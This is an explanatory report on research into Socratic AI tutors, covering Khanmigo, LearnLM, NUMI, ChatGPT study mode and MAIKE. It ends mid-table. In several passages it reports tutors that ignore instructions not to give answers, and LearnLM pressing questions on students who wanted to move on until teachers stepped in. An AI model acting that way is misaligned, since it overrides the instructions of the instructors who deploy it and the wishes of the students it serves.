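Khanmigo is an AI tutor built to ask questions and withhold answers. Khan Academy, an American nonprofit known for its free online lessons and practice problems, released it in 2023 after getting early access to OpenAI's GPT-4. Kristen DiCerbo, the organisation's chief learning officer, told Education Week (2025) that she was first amazed that she could change the model's replies with instructions in ordinary English. One instruction began "You are a Socratic tutor" and told the model to lead students to answers instead of giving them.

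A student who got stuck on a Khan Academy problem could click an icon to open a chat with Khanmigo, then type a message or choose a suggested one. Khanmigo was therefore a reactive tutor, which waits for the student to ask, rather than a proactive one, which steps in by itself, for example after a mistake. It replied with hints, questions and small steps, but it also explained some things directly. When one student asked what "perpendicular" meant, Khanmigo explained that perpendicular lines meet at a 90-degree angle, then asked whether the student could see any in the picture.

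According to *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026), Khan Academy's rule is that Khanmigo should never give away the final answer. But students on the platform can also open ready-made hints or worked examples that take them through the whole solution, so they can see how to solve a problem without asking Khanmigo.

### The trial

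*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a test of Khan Academy with Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years from 2024 to 2026. The students were behind in maths and were scheduled for an extra daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy. Of the 53 grades across all the schools, 28 were assigned the programme and 25 were not.

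The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons. In these lessons, four schools used no maths software, four used only software, and ten combined software with other teaching. None of the software had a conversational tutor.

Students in the programme practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week, much less than scheduled, because schools often shortened or cancelled sessions. The main outcome was their score on a standardised maths test that the district gives every term. Students take the test without Khanmigo, so it measures independent performance.

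Students who improved enough left the remedial sessions. If the programme worked, more students would leave, and those who stayed would be the ones it had helped least. Oreopoulos and Low therefore kept everyone in the sample, including students who had left the sessions. By the final term, 40% of the sample no longer attended.

| School year | Effect of being in a chosen grade | Implied effect of a full year in the sessions |
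|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 0.02 SD (could be chance) | 0.02 SD |
| 2025–26 | 0.08 SD | 0.14 SD |
| Both years combined | 0.06 SD (could be chance) | 0.09 SD |

The last column adjusts for the leavers. In the second year, students in the chosen grades spent on average 61% of their terms in the sessions, so the calculation is:

0.084 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.14 SD.

This assumes that the programme did nothing for students once they had left. If they kept some of the benefit, 0.14 is too high.

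A gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD is near the bottom of the medium range in Kraft's benchmarks. It is a decent return on a licence that costs about $15 per student per year. Intensive human tutoring produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 SD but costs several thousand dollars per student.

### Practice or tutoring?

The chosen grades got Khan Academy's exercises, a study plan based on each student's test scores, and Khanmigo together, so the trial measured their combined effect. Isolating Khanmigo's effect would have required another group that used Khan Academy with the tutor switched off. The trial would also have needed a group whose tutor explained the material instead of asking questions, to compare the two approaches.

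Oreopoulos and Low nevertheless think that practice produced most of the gain. Taryn Eames and colleagues had earlier estimated what an hour of practice on Khan Academy is worth without Khanmigo. They found 0.0047 SD per hour on average, and 0.0086 SD in classes whose practice led most efficiently to mastered skills. In the second year of the Tennessee trial, students in the chosen grades practised for 10.8 hours on average, so practice alone should have raised their scores by somewhere between these two amounts:

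10.8 × 0.0047 ≈ 0.05 SD

10.8 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.09 SD.

The measured effect, 0.08 SD, falls between them. It is near the top, though, and Eames and colleagues found that weaker students gain less from each hour. Oreopoulos and Low credit the supervised sessions for the high return, but Khanmigo could also have helped. The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range from almost nothing to about 0.16 SD, so a modest contribution from the tutor remains possible.

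The researchers also argue from a comparison of students within the programme. Students who mastered more skills each week improved more. After adjusting for the number of skills mastered, the researchers found that students who chatted more with Khanmigo did not improve more. This is weak evidence against the tutor, because Khanmigo, if it helps at all, presumably does so by helping students master skills, and the adjustment would hide that benefit. The stronger argument is that students hardly used Khanmigo.

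Oreopoulos and Low had also planned to report scores on Tennessee's annual state test, but they had not added them to the paper by the end of November 2026. These scores matter because Khan Academy uses the district's test, not the state test, to choose each student's exercises, so the programme may have prepared students for the district's test in particular.

### What the students typed

Oreopoulos and Low could match second-year messages from 563 students in 16 schools to the students' practice records. They divided the practice into sessions, each lasting from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. More than half of the roughly 100,000 sessions contained a mistake.

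Almost all the students (96%) sent Khanmigo at least one message. Few made a habit of it.

| Share in which the student messaged Khanmigo | Lightest tenth of users | Median student | Heaviest tenth of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days with any practice | 9% or less | 33% | 71% or more |
| All exercise sessions | 3% or less | 14% | 40% or more |
| Sessions with a mistake | 4% or less | 17% | 50% or more |

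Students sent Khanmigo only slightly more messages in sessions where they made a mistake, averaging 1.1 compared with 0.8 in sessions without one. When they did write to it after a mistake, they typically sent three messages.

The researchers sorted the messages into five kinds. The examples are theirs, slightly reworded to keep the students anonymous.

| Kind of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
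| Bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested message | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer." |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Low effort, including requests for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off task | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

Some students refused to answer Khanmigo's questions. When it asked one student what they noticed about a rectangle's rows and columns, the student replied, "just give me it", and added that there was no point in redoing the problem after getting it wrong, which makes sense for a student who cares only about the score.

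The bare answers are harder to interpret. In one conversation about area, Khanmigo asked a student how they got 48, and the student wrote "6 x 8". Khanmigo said that this was the area of a rectangle and asked what to do next for triangles. The student wrote "2 rectangles". When Khanmigo asked for the side lengths, the student wrote "10, 6". Khanmigo then gave a hint to look again at the first rectangle, and the student wrote "2, 10".

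This student may have been trying numbers until Khanmigo accepted one, or may have been following the argument and giving only numbers because Khanmigo asked about side lengths. Plato's slave boy also gave mostly short answers. Oreopoulos and Low say that their data cannot distinguish minimal engagement from compliance with a Socratic tutor. Giving the student a similar problem without Khanmigo would help to tell them apart, as would asking questions that a number can't answer, such as why the student multiplied 6 by 8.

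The clicks are also ambiguous. One suggested message read, "Help me solve this. Ask me one question at a time." A student who clicked it literally requested Socratic tutoring, but in words that Khan Academy had written.

The 14.5% of messages that contained a question or some reasoning probably understates how often students were thinking about the maths. It is a better measure of how often they put their thinking into words without much prompting, which they rarely did.

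### Did the questions drive students away?

In *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, Barshay (2026) writes that many students tried to get answers out of Khanmigo and largely stopped using it when it responded with questions and hints. Some students surely did, but every student in the programme had a Khanmigo that withheld answers, so the trial can't show whether they would have used it more if it had given answers more readily. Requests for the answer were also only part of the 12.6% of messages that the researchers classed as low effort.

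Oreopoulos and Low offer a more general explanation. Asking for help takes effort now and brings an uncertain benefit later, and struggling students are the least likely to ask. Students have made little use of other AI tutors too. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a Stanford University study of young children who were supposed to spend an hour a week with an AI reading tutor. Those who worked without a human helper averaged about two minutes a week in an after-school programme and five minutes in class. Many never logged on.

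One of Khan Academy's own product tests provides more direct evidence of resistance. Khanmigo uses a second program to check the maths, and this program's lengthy advice seemed to lead Khanmigo to give answers away. Udeshi and colleagues restricted the advice and compared the two versions in live conversations. Answer leakage before students had submitted an attempt fell by about 85%. The researchers' measure of cognitive engagement, which distinguishes students who reason from those who passively ask for answers, also fell, by 18%. The researchers had the impression that students who got fewer answers spent more of the conversation asking for them.

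Yet the conversations became about 8% longer, so withholding answers did not make students leave at once, and some apparently kept pressing for answers. The test can't show whether students were less likely to open Khanmigo the next day, which would be expected if Barshay's account is right.

Students may also have avoided Khanmigo for reasons unrelated to its questions. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher in Indiana who tried an early version, found that her students were frustrated both because it wouldn't give them the answer and because it sometimes made mistakes. Mistakes matter because students who are asked to keep working need to trust that the work will help them.

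### Khan's reading and the redesign

In 2023 Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, predicted that AI would be perhaps the biggest positive transformation in the history of education because it would give every student a personal tutor. The Miami Herald's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, a reprint of a 2026 Chalkbeat article, quotes his later verdict on Khanmigo: "For a lot of students, it was a non-event." He compared it to sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to ask for help, which he said some would do but most wouldn't. DiCerbo said that students are not very good at asking questions, which is a serious problem for a tutor that can only respond to what they ask.

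Khan made these remarks before the Tennessee results came out. He later objected to people who took the remarks to mean that AI tutoring had failed. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he explains that he was talking about the first version of Khanmigo, and that it behaved like a human tutor for the students who engaged with it. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it.

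In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan praised the trial when it appeared in August 2026 and conceded that students had used Khanmigo infrequently. He prefers the figure of 0.14 SD to the lower ones and stresses that most of the control group also had maths software. The point about software is fair, because it means the programme did better than what the district was already using. His account of the 0.14 figure is mistaken. He writes that the researchers isolated the students who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year, but they scaled up the effect on everyone and deliberately avoided that comparison. He also suggests that the effect might have been even larger if the most successful students hadn't left, but the scaling already assigns the entire gain to the students in the sessions, including any that the leavers kept.

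Khan Academy responded to the low use by changing Khanmigo on 29 January 2026, while the trial was still running, so that the chat opened automatically soon after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, even in sessions where they made a mistake.

A fuller redesign reached American schools in the summer of 2026, after the trial ended. According to Barshay, a student who asks for help before trying a problem now gets little more than a hint and some encouragement. After a wrong answer, Khanmigo appears automatically and offers to work through the problem with the student. This timing is closer to VanLehn's finding that students learn from explanations mainly once they are stuck. Chalkbeat describes a smaller experiment in the same school district in which Oreopoulos and colleagues also tried a tutor that appears unprompted.

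Khan Academy has some evidence that it can improve Khanmigo for the students who use it. Between October 2025 and April 2026, it tested whether students could solve the next problem without help after a conversation with Khanmigo. Giving Khanmigo a summary of the student's recent work raised the success rate by 3.4%, and having it offer a review of earlier skills the student had not mastered raised it by 2.7%. These tests compared versions of Khanmigo, so they do not show how much better any version is than practising without a tutor. They also measured learning only minutes later.

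Students can still ignore the new Khanmigo, and schools can turn it off, but Khan wants to make it harder to avoid the struggle. He told Barshay that he plans to let a problem students redo with the tutor's help after a mistake count towards the correct answers they need. This would give the student who saw no point in redoing a problem a reason to do it, but also a reason to type whatever gets them through Khanmigo's questions fastest.

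## Tutors built into the lesson

In Tennessee, Khanmigo mostly relied on students to write to it first, and they seldom did. The Hechinger Report describes an AI tutor that relies less on students' questions because it also matches the difficulty of practice problems to the student. Angel Chung, a doctoral student at the Wharton School, invented it.

Tutors that step in after a mistake reach students who wouldn't have asked for help, and students usually have to try the problem first. These tutors may improve learning, but they give students less say in what help they get.

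### Explaining a mistake or asking about it

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, ran the most direct test so far of asking learners questions against explaining things to them. They recruited 400 American adults online to learn how to turn a description of a fence into an equation. All had failed a screening question about a farmer who has 200 feet of fencing for a rectangular enclosure beside a river. The river side needs no fence, so one correct answer is x + 2y = 200. The study excluded another 470 people who answered correctly.

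The 400 then tried three practice problems, about a fence with a gate, a fence with internal dividers, and a fence made of materials with different prices. For each problem they sketched the fence and typed an equation. The researchers had randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of feedback:

- The correct-answer group saw whether they were right, and the correct equation.
- The generic-explanation group also saw a labelled diagram and a ready-made explanation of the correct equation.
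- The personalised-explanation group saw all of this and, after a mistake, two or three sentences about what they had done wrong. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote these on the spot.
- The Socratic group chatted with the same model, which had instructions to withhold the answer and guide them to it with questions.

The researchers gave the Socratic tutor the correct equation and the ready-made explanation. A separate program checked each equation people typed, so the tutor could not mistake a wrong answer for a right one. If someone had not found the equation after six replies, the program changed the tutor's instructions so that it stated and explained the answer.

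In the gate problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one of the sides of length x has a 10-foot gate that needs no fencing. The four sides add up to 2x + 2y, and the gate saves 10 feet, so the equation is

2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

One participant typed x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be if there were no gate, and the participant correctly gave 2x + 2y. The tutor then asked how the gate would change the amount of fencing. The participant went back to x + 2y = 500 and explained, "we don't need that side so I removed one x". The tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just 10 feet of it, and how to write the length of that side without the opening. The participant replied, "Oh, it'd be 2x+2y-10=500".

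The tutor's early questions showed what the participant was thinking. Someone who types x + 2y = 500 may have forgotten that a rectangle has four sides, or may believe that the gate replaces a whole side. A personalised explanation is based only on the equation, so it can easily address the wrong mistake. The tutor's last question was leading, because it pointed out the difference between a side and a gap and even mentioned subtracting, but the participant still had to put this into an equation.

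### What the questions added

People in the Socratic group made 206 mistakes and corrected 131 of them (64%) with the tutor's help. Everyone then took a test without help. Three of its questions were harder versions of the practice problems, such as a fence with two gates. One had a missing side, like the screening question, and one combined several features.

| Average | Correct answer | Generic explanation | Personalised explanation | Socratic tutor |
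|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on practised skills | 41% | 48% | 42% | 54% |
| Score on the missing-side question | 66% | 64% | 60% | 66% |
| Score on the combined question | 46% | 41% | 36% | 42% |
| Minutes of practice | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| Frustration (1 to 6) | 3.13 | 3.23 | 3.05 | 2.53 |

On the practised skills, the Socratic group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) higher than the average of the two explanation groups. It had no reliable advantage on the other two questions. The 9-point difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) and is partly due to the low scores of the personalised-explanation group. The Socratic group led the generic-explanation group by about 6 points.

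Asher and colleagues did not expect this gain, which is one reason to take it seriously. Before collecting data, they publicly registered the prediction that Socratic tutoring would take much longer without improving learning. They also predicted that people would find it more draining, but the Socratic group reported less frustration than the explanation groups (by 0.39 SD) and more interest (by 0.38 SD), even though their session lasted nearly twice as long. The reduction in how draining the session felt was greatest for people who had done worst on the screening question, whom the researchers had expected the questions to frustrate.

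People's opinions of the feedback were a poor guide to how much it taught them. They rated explanations as more helpful than the correct answer alone, but explanations did not reliably raise their scores. The Socratic group believed more strongly than the explanation groups that the session had prepared them for the test. This difference was 0.52 SD, about twice the Socratic group's lead in scores.

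The extra time may explain some of the gain. The Socratic group spent six more minutes practicing than the other groups, who took a little over two minutes per problem. In that time, the other groups could have done nearly three more problems and doubled their practice. Asher and colleagues predict that the tutor would still do better for people with large gaps in their knowledge, but they have not tested this. They also tested people immediately after practice, so nobody knows whether the advantage would have lasted a day.

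The Socratic group was also the only one that could retry a problem after a mistake. A program could offer that without asking questions or using AI. Asher and colleagues think tutoring works by turning mistakes into successes. They found that each mistake a person corrected was associated with a score 0.41 SD higher, even after they adjusted for how many problems the person got right the first time. But people who understand more are also more likely to correct their mistakes, so this is weak evidence that correcting them caused the higher scores.

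The Socratic tutor also explained the equation after people found it, and gave the answer to those who were still stuck after six replies. The experiment therefore compares telling people straight away with asking them first and telling them afterwards, and doesn't test a tutor that never gives the answer. Kapur recommends roughly the same order of asking first and telling afterwards, although his students struggle for much longer and without hints.

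Asher and colleagues expect questions to add little when people can solve a problem alone, or when they are so far behind that they can't answer even the smaller questions. The first prediction fits VanLehn's experiments, in which dialogue clearly beat reading only when the material was too advanced for the students. The tutor cost about 12 cents per person, so price would seldom be a reason to avoid it.

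### Questions that outlast a student's patience

The adults in this experiment had agreed to a short session for $4. A class of teenagers may have less patience. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. In May and June 2025, they used a proactive AI tutor on Eedi, a maths platform already part of their lessons.

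Eedi's questions are multiple-choice, and each wrong option matches a common misconception, so a student's choice suggests what they have misunderstood. When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, help appeared automatically. For 91 students, this was a ready-made hint about the misconception. The other 74 got a typed chat. The platform randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini with extra training for teaching. These students therefore got both kinds of tutor at different times, and the screen didn't show which one they had.

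LearnLM's prompt specified a "clipped, Socratic style", with one question at a time and no answers. It also included the student's wrong answer, the likely misconception and an explanation of the correct answer. Human tutors, all qualified teachers, checked every message LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it before the student saw it.

The researchers measured three outcomes, adjusted for how well the students had been doing before the trial.

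| Correct answers after help | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one later try in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Students with either kind of tutor did much better on the second try than those given hints, but they had just discussed that same question. Even a student who ruled out their first answer and guessed among the rest would be right a third of the time.

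The next unit is a better test of learning because it covered a new topic that built on the last one. Students helped by LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points more likely to get its first question right than those helped by a human tutor alone. The 95% interval for this difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so LearnLM may have been much better or slightly worse. The LearnLM Team puts the probability that it was better at 93.6%. That is encouraging, but this was the largest of three differences between the two kinds of tutor, so it is the most likely to be inflated by chance. LearnLM's 10-point lead over hints is more certain (4.6 to 15.4 points). Students answered these questions on the same day as the tutoring, so neither comparison shows lasting learning.

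The supervising tutors found only five factual errors in LearnLM's 3,617 drafts and approved 74% of the drafts without changes. They changed the remaining 926, and 44.3% of these edits, or about one draft in nine overall, adjusted the pace of the conversation. Often LearnLM had kept asking questions for longer than the student wanted. One tutor said LearnLM would ask students to explain an answer they had already got right, and imitated their usual response: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

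In one such case, LearnLM drafted a message telling a student that the answer was correct and asking why. The tutor kept the praise but replaced the question with an explanation that, after subtracting 3, you have to multiply the whole of p − 3 by 4. The student could then move on without answering.

It is hard to say whether LearnLM or the teachers were right. LearnLM's prompt suggested digging deeper because a student who picks the correct option may have guessed. A tutor who drops the question respects the student's wish to leave but never finds out whether the student understood. The prompt also told LearnLM to let students go if they asked, but students can lose interest long before they say so. Experienced teachers seem to notice this sooner, and they judged that many of the questions were not worth irritating students.

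Although LearnLM was Socratic and did well, the trial does not isolate the effect of questioning. The two kinds of chat differed in who wrote the messages, but not necessarily in how many questions they contained, because human tutors working alone could ask as many as they liked. LearnLM may have done better because it explained some topics more clearly, as one tutor thought, or because a supervising tutor could choose between LearnLM's idea and their own. Chats also differ from hints in many ways besides the questions, such as giving students a real teacher's attention.

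The tutors may also have made the two kinds of chat more alike. They switched between supervising LearnLM and teaching alone, often on the same day, and three of the five interviewed said they had learned from its messages. One said her main goal used to be to identify the misconception herself, whereas LearnLM asked students why they had chosen their answer. If she began asking this in her own chats, the trial would understate LearnLM's advantage. The results also don't show how LearnLM would have done without the tutors, because they corrected its pace so often.

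### A test one week later

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) let an AI tutor talk to students without a teacher checking its messages. They built a practice website called NUMI and tried it in the same Tennessee school district where Khanmigo was tried. Nearly 7,000 students in grades 6 to 8 used it for one lesson of about 50 minutes in March 2026, and more than 6,000 of them took a short test a week later. The delayed test and the roughly equal time for all students avoid two weaknesses of the fence experiment.

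All the students watched a video and practised problems on the website, and a randomly chosen half also had the AI tutor. Students without the tutor saw a worked solution after a wrong answer. When a student with the tutor made a first mistake, the tutor named the likely misconception and went through the solution one step at a time, checking each step with a question the student could skip, such as a choice between two options. After later mistakes, the tutor alternated between worked solutions and these walk-throughs. Students could also ask for help getting started, and the tutor would introduce an approach and offer two possible first steps, one of them wrong.

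The researchers suspected that students who can move on after a mistake have little reason to think about a tutor's questions. They therefore also randomly assigned half the students, some with the AI tutor and some without, to a mastery rule that required three correct answers in a row before the next part of the lesson.

Among students without the AI tutor, the mastery rule raised the share who got three correct answers in a row in the first exercise from 30% to 58%, and led students to do almost five more problems on average. A week later, students under the rule did no better on the test than those who had been free to move on. Some may have reached three by guessing or by getting used to one type of problem. This result suggests that educational programs shouldn't treat a run of correct answers as proof of learning, as many do.

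The AI tutor looked most useful in combination with the rule.

| First exercise, students under the mastery rule | Worked solutions only | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Problems completed | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| Next attempt correct after a mistake | 32% | 40% |
| Minutes from a mistake to the next correct answer | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Test a week later, practised topic | 37.0% | 40.2% |
| Test a week later, topic not practised | 33.9% | 34.1% |

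Students with the AI tutor recovered from a mistake in fewer attempts, but each recovery took longer. They did about 30% fewer problems in the first exercise, yet scored about 3 percentage points higher on it a week later. They had no advantage on the topic they had not practised, as one would expect if the tutor had taught them something about the topic they did practise. The 3-point difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.065). It is small, but practising a topic without the AI tutor or the mastery rule raised scores on this exercise by only about 4 points.

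The rest of the test offers less support. Under the mastery rule, students with the AI tutor scored only about 1 point higher on the second exercise, which fewer of them had time to reach. Without the rule, the tutor made no clear difference on either exercise. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* quotes Philip Oreopoulos saying the study provides "at least some hints that it has some positive value", which seems about right.

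Oreopoulos and colleagues also report that the gain came only from topics they classed as more difficult, where the AI tutor raised scores from 44% to 50%. This would make sense if questions help most when students are stuck. But students without the AI tutor scored lower on the topics classed as easier (30%) than on the difficult ones (44%), so the difficulty labels may be unreliable.

Building the tutor into the exercises dealt with the problem of students who never ask for help. Under the mastery rule, students with the AI tutor averaged 2.3 walk-throughs after mistakes in a single lesson, and 42% typed at least one message about the maths. The walk-throughs started automatically, so these figures don't show how hard students were thinking.

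Comparing the AI tutor with the worked solutions is close to comparing eliciting with telling, since students in both groups had the same problems, videos and solutions. But the AI tutor also explained steps, and some of its benefit came from the help it gave before an attempt. When the researchers tried to remove the effect of that help, the AI group's advantage immediately after a mistake on the first problem nearly disappeared, but a good part of its advantage after a mistake on the second remained. The walk-throughs therefore probably helped in their own right, though this calculation relies on more assumptions than the test results do.

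### Assistants that instructors design

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit when assistants were part of a university course for a whole term. They asked instructors in statistics, data analysis and similar subjects to design AI tools for their own classes, and randomly chose which classes would get the tools immediately and which would wait at least a term. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The researchers compared each class's exam scores with its scores in earlier terms, and used only exams that students took in person, under supervision and without AI.

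Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (SD) more in the classes with the new tools when measured from individual student records, or 0.26 SD more when measured from class averages. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges from almost zero to more than 0.5 SD. The instructors also used their own exams, which often show larger effects than standardised tests. The researchers excluded ten sets of results because the exams did not reliably prevent AI use, which was sensible, although they had not planned it in advance.

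Socratic coaching was one of the most popular designs. Li and colleagues sorted the tools used in 30 classes by purpose and found such coaching in 19. Some coaches withheld the final answers to practice problems, one asked follow-up questions before students could move on in a quiz, and another helped students find errors in their code without writing the code for them.

The researchers did not analyse the Socratic coaches separately because the trial was too small to distinguish the effects of different designs. The tools in an average class also served three purposes. Of the 30 classes, 25 had a guide that explained concepts or answered practical questions about the course on demand, and 18 had tools for extra practice and exam preparation. The trial therefore does not show how much of the gain, if any, came from the Socratic coaches.

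Of the 1,414 students who gave an informative answer about what they liked about the tools, 49% mentioned practice or exam preparation, 33% mentioned help with remembering, understanding or solving problems, and only 2% mentioned support for critical thinking. Among those who criticised the tools or suggested improvements, 20% wanted clearer or deeper explanations. Few students seem to have thought of the tools mainly as something that made them reason for themselves, though what students like is not always what teaches them.

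Li and colleagues attribute the success to the instructors' knowledge of their own students, and contrast it with the poor results of standard chatbots. This is plausible, but no classes in the trial used a standard tutor, so the trial cannot show that an instructor's design works better. Students in the waiting classes could presumably use ordinary chatbots in their own time. If this did some harm, part of the gain may have come from giving students a better alternative.

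Making a tool part of a course did not ensure that students used it. About half of the 25 instructors interviewed described uneven use, and one said that students "don't use it unless you give bonus points" or make it a requirement. Prompts also did not always stop the assistant from giving answers. Another instructor rewrote the instructions several times, but the assistant "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

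## Making a language model ask rather than answer

An instructor who tells an assistant not to give answers is working against the way developers train chatbots. A language model first learns to predict text. Its developer then usually shows people pairs of replies to the same message and asks them to pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score r that predicts their choices:

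chance that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

Suppose people prefer "x is 5" to "what could you do to both sides?" 80% of the time. The answer's score must then be about 1.4 higher than the question's, and the developer trains the chatbot to write replies that score well. People judge a reply as soon as they have read it, without finding out whether the user could solve the next equation alone, so the scores don't measure the main benefit a question might have.

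Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, looked at 10,512 questions that Chinese primary-school pupils had typed into the website Dr. Curious. Every model they tested revealed the key scientific terms in its first reply more than 96% of the time, and a model ten times larger was no better. A developer who wants a model to ask questions instead can add instructions, build a system that goes through several steps before replying, or retrain the model with a different reward.

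### Study modes

OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced a setting in which ChatGPT works through a problem with the user step by step. OpenAI started by adding instructions, written with teachers, scientists and education specialists, to the ordinary model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT*, users get questions, hints and prompts for reflection suited to their level. The mode also splits difficult topics into small parts and checks understanding with quizzes and open-ended tasks.

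Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude in April 2025, at first for universities. BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* describes both this mode and ChatGPT's study mode as guiding students to an answer without doing the work for them. Google added Guided Learning to Gemini in August 2025, which relied less on instructions alone because it also drew on Google's work on LearnLM.

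How well a model follows such instructions varies a great deal. In de Souza, Mehta and colleagues' *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026), six judges pretended to be beginners learning the programming language C. They prompted three free chatbots from mid-2025 to teach by the Socratic method in some conversations and with examples in others. Both prompts told the chatbot not to give solutions. The judges held 150 conversations with each chatbot under each prompt and noted whether it gave the complete program straight away.

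| Gave the full solution at once | Socratic prompt | Examples prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4.1 mini) | 0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 30.0% | 70.7% |

ChatGPT followed the ban on giving answers when its main task was to ask questions, but broke it in a fifth of conversations when its main task was to show examples. A teacher who only forbids answers may do worse than one who also tells the chatbot what to do instead. Gemini rarely gave answers away, but it could spend too long on basics. Given an exercise about arrays, it might start with questions about variables and still be asking them when the conversation ended, after five to ten exchanges.

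Study mode can also go too fast. The reviewer in Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* asked for help with calculus and got the equivalent of two pages of dense textbook prose. The mode worked better after the reviewer asked it to slow down, but a struggling student may not think to ask.

Users start ChatGPT's study mode by typing @study or picking "Study" from a menu, according to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*. Students can switch it off whenever they want a direct answer, according to AVID Open Access' *Explore ChatGPT Study Mode*. This respects their choice of what help to get, but it also means study mode mostly reaches students who already want to work.

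OpenAI has since made the setting harder for younger users to overlook. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) announced reminders that steer teenagers towards study mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut with homework, and "study hours", when the mode is on by default. *ChatGPT for Teens*, a help page current in early December 2026, says that the teenager or a linked parent can set these hours, and that they don't block access to ChatGPT. Study hours suit the student who wants questions on Monday but begs for an answer on Thursday night, because Monday's choice stays in place unless the student undoes it. If a parent sets the hours, they protect the parent's choice instead of the student's.

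According to *ChatGPT Edu Study Mode Now Available*, a notice from the Californian university CSUN, the instructions behind ChatGPT's study mode can produce inconsistent behaviour and mistakes, and OpenAI planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models. In March 2026, the company still described study mode as running on custom instructions.

### OpenAI's own trial

That description comes from OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), which also reports a randomised study of more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with Google's AI summaries turned off. Two other groups each had access to a different version of study mode. The sessions lasted about 40 minutes, and OpenAI's results include everyone who had access to study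 mode, even students who barely used it.

In microeconomics, students with study mode scored roughly 15% higher than the control group. This is a relative difference, so if the control group had averaged 60 points, students with study mode would have averaged about 69. In neuroscience, their scores were slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Technical problems also reduced the time some of them spent studying neuroscience.

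A clear gain in one of two subjects is encouraging, but the control group had no AI, so the study can't show whether the questions helped. At Middlebury, students with ordinary ChatGPT also outscored students who had only the web. To test study mode's instructions, OpenAI would have needed another group that used ChatGPT without them. OpenAI also gives the gain as a percentage rather than in standard deviations, which makes it hard to compare with the other effects in this report, and it reports no later test.

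OpenAI accepts that a single exam is a poor measure of lasting effects. It is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford University to test longer-term measures on nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. These include how long students persist when they find something difficult and whether they or the model direct their studies, which comes closer to measuring autonomy than an exam score does.

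### A tutor that diagnoses before it asks

A prompt like study mode's requires one model to find the weak point in a student's work, decide what to ask about it, word the question well and hold back the answer, all at once. In *Thinking Is Not Writing*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) split these tasks into separate requests to a small language model. Their system, MAIKE, helps students improve an argumentative essay without writing any of it for them.

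They illustrate it with an invented student who writes that AI makes learning easier because it gives answers quickly, and that getting the right answer means we have learned. MAIKE proceeds as follows:

1. It labels the claims, reasons and rebuttals in the essay and marks each as strong or weak. It also judges the essay's logic, its presentation and its treatment of opposing views.
2. It writes eight questions about the weaknesses and picks one. Here it asks how a right answer shows that someone has learned.
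3. In "Think" mode it discusses this question. After each message it updates its notes on what the student seems to understand, drafts three replies and sends the most suitable. The student decides that a right answer might only show that they copied it.
4. In "Write" mode it asks how the student will change the essay. The student chooses the change and the wording.
5. When the student resubmits the essay, MAIKE compares the two versions and starts again.

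Each mode ends after five exchanges, or sooner if the student wants to move on. This limits the over-questioning that teachers kept having to correct in LearnLM. However, MAIKE never shows its diagnosis, so a student can't tell when a question rests on a misreading of the essay.

Favero and colleagues tested the system with 65 students at four Swiss secondary schools in June and July 2026. Each student wrote an essay alone, then had about an hour to revise it with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned students to MAIKE or a control chatbot. The control had the same underlying model, interface and two modes, but only one tutoring prompt, which also forbade it to give answers or write text. Teachers who didn't know which chatbot a student had used scored the essays. The results exclude three students who hardly did the task.

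| | MAIKE (30 students) | One-prompt chatbot (32 students) |
|---|---|---|
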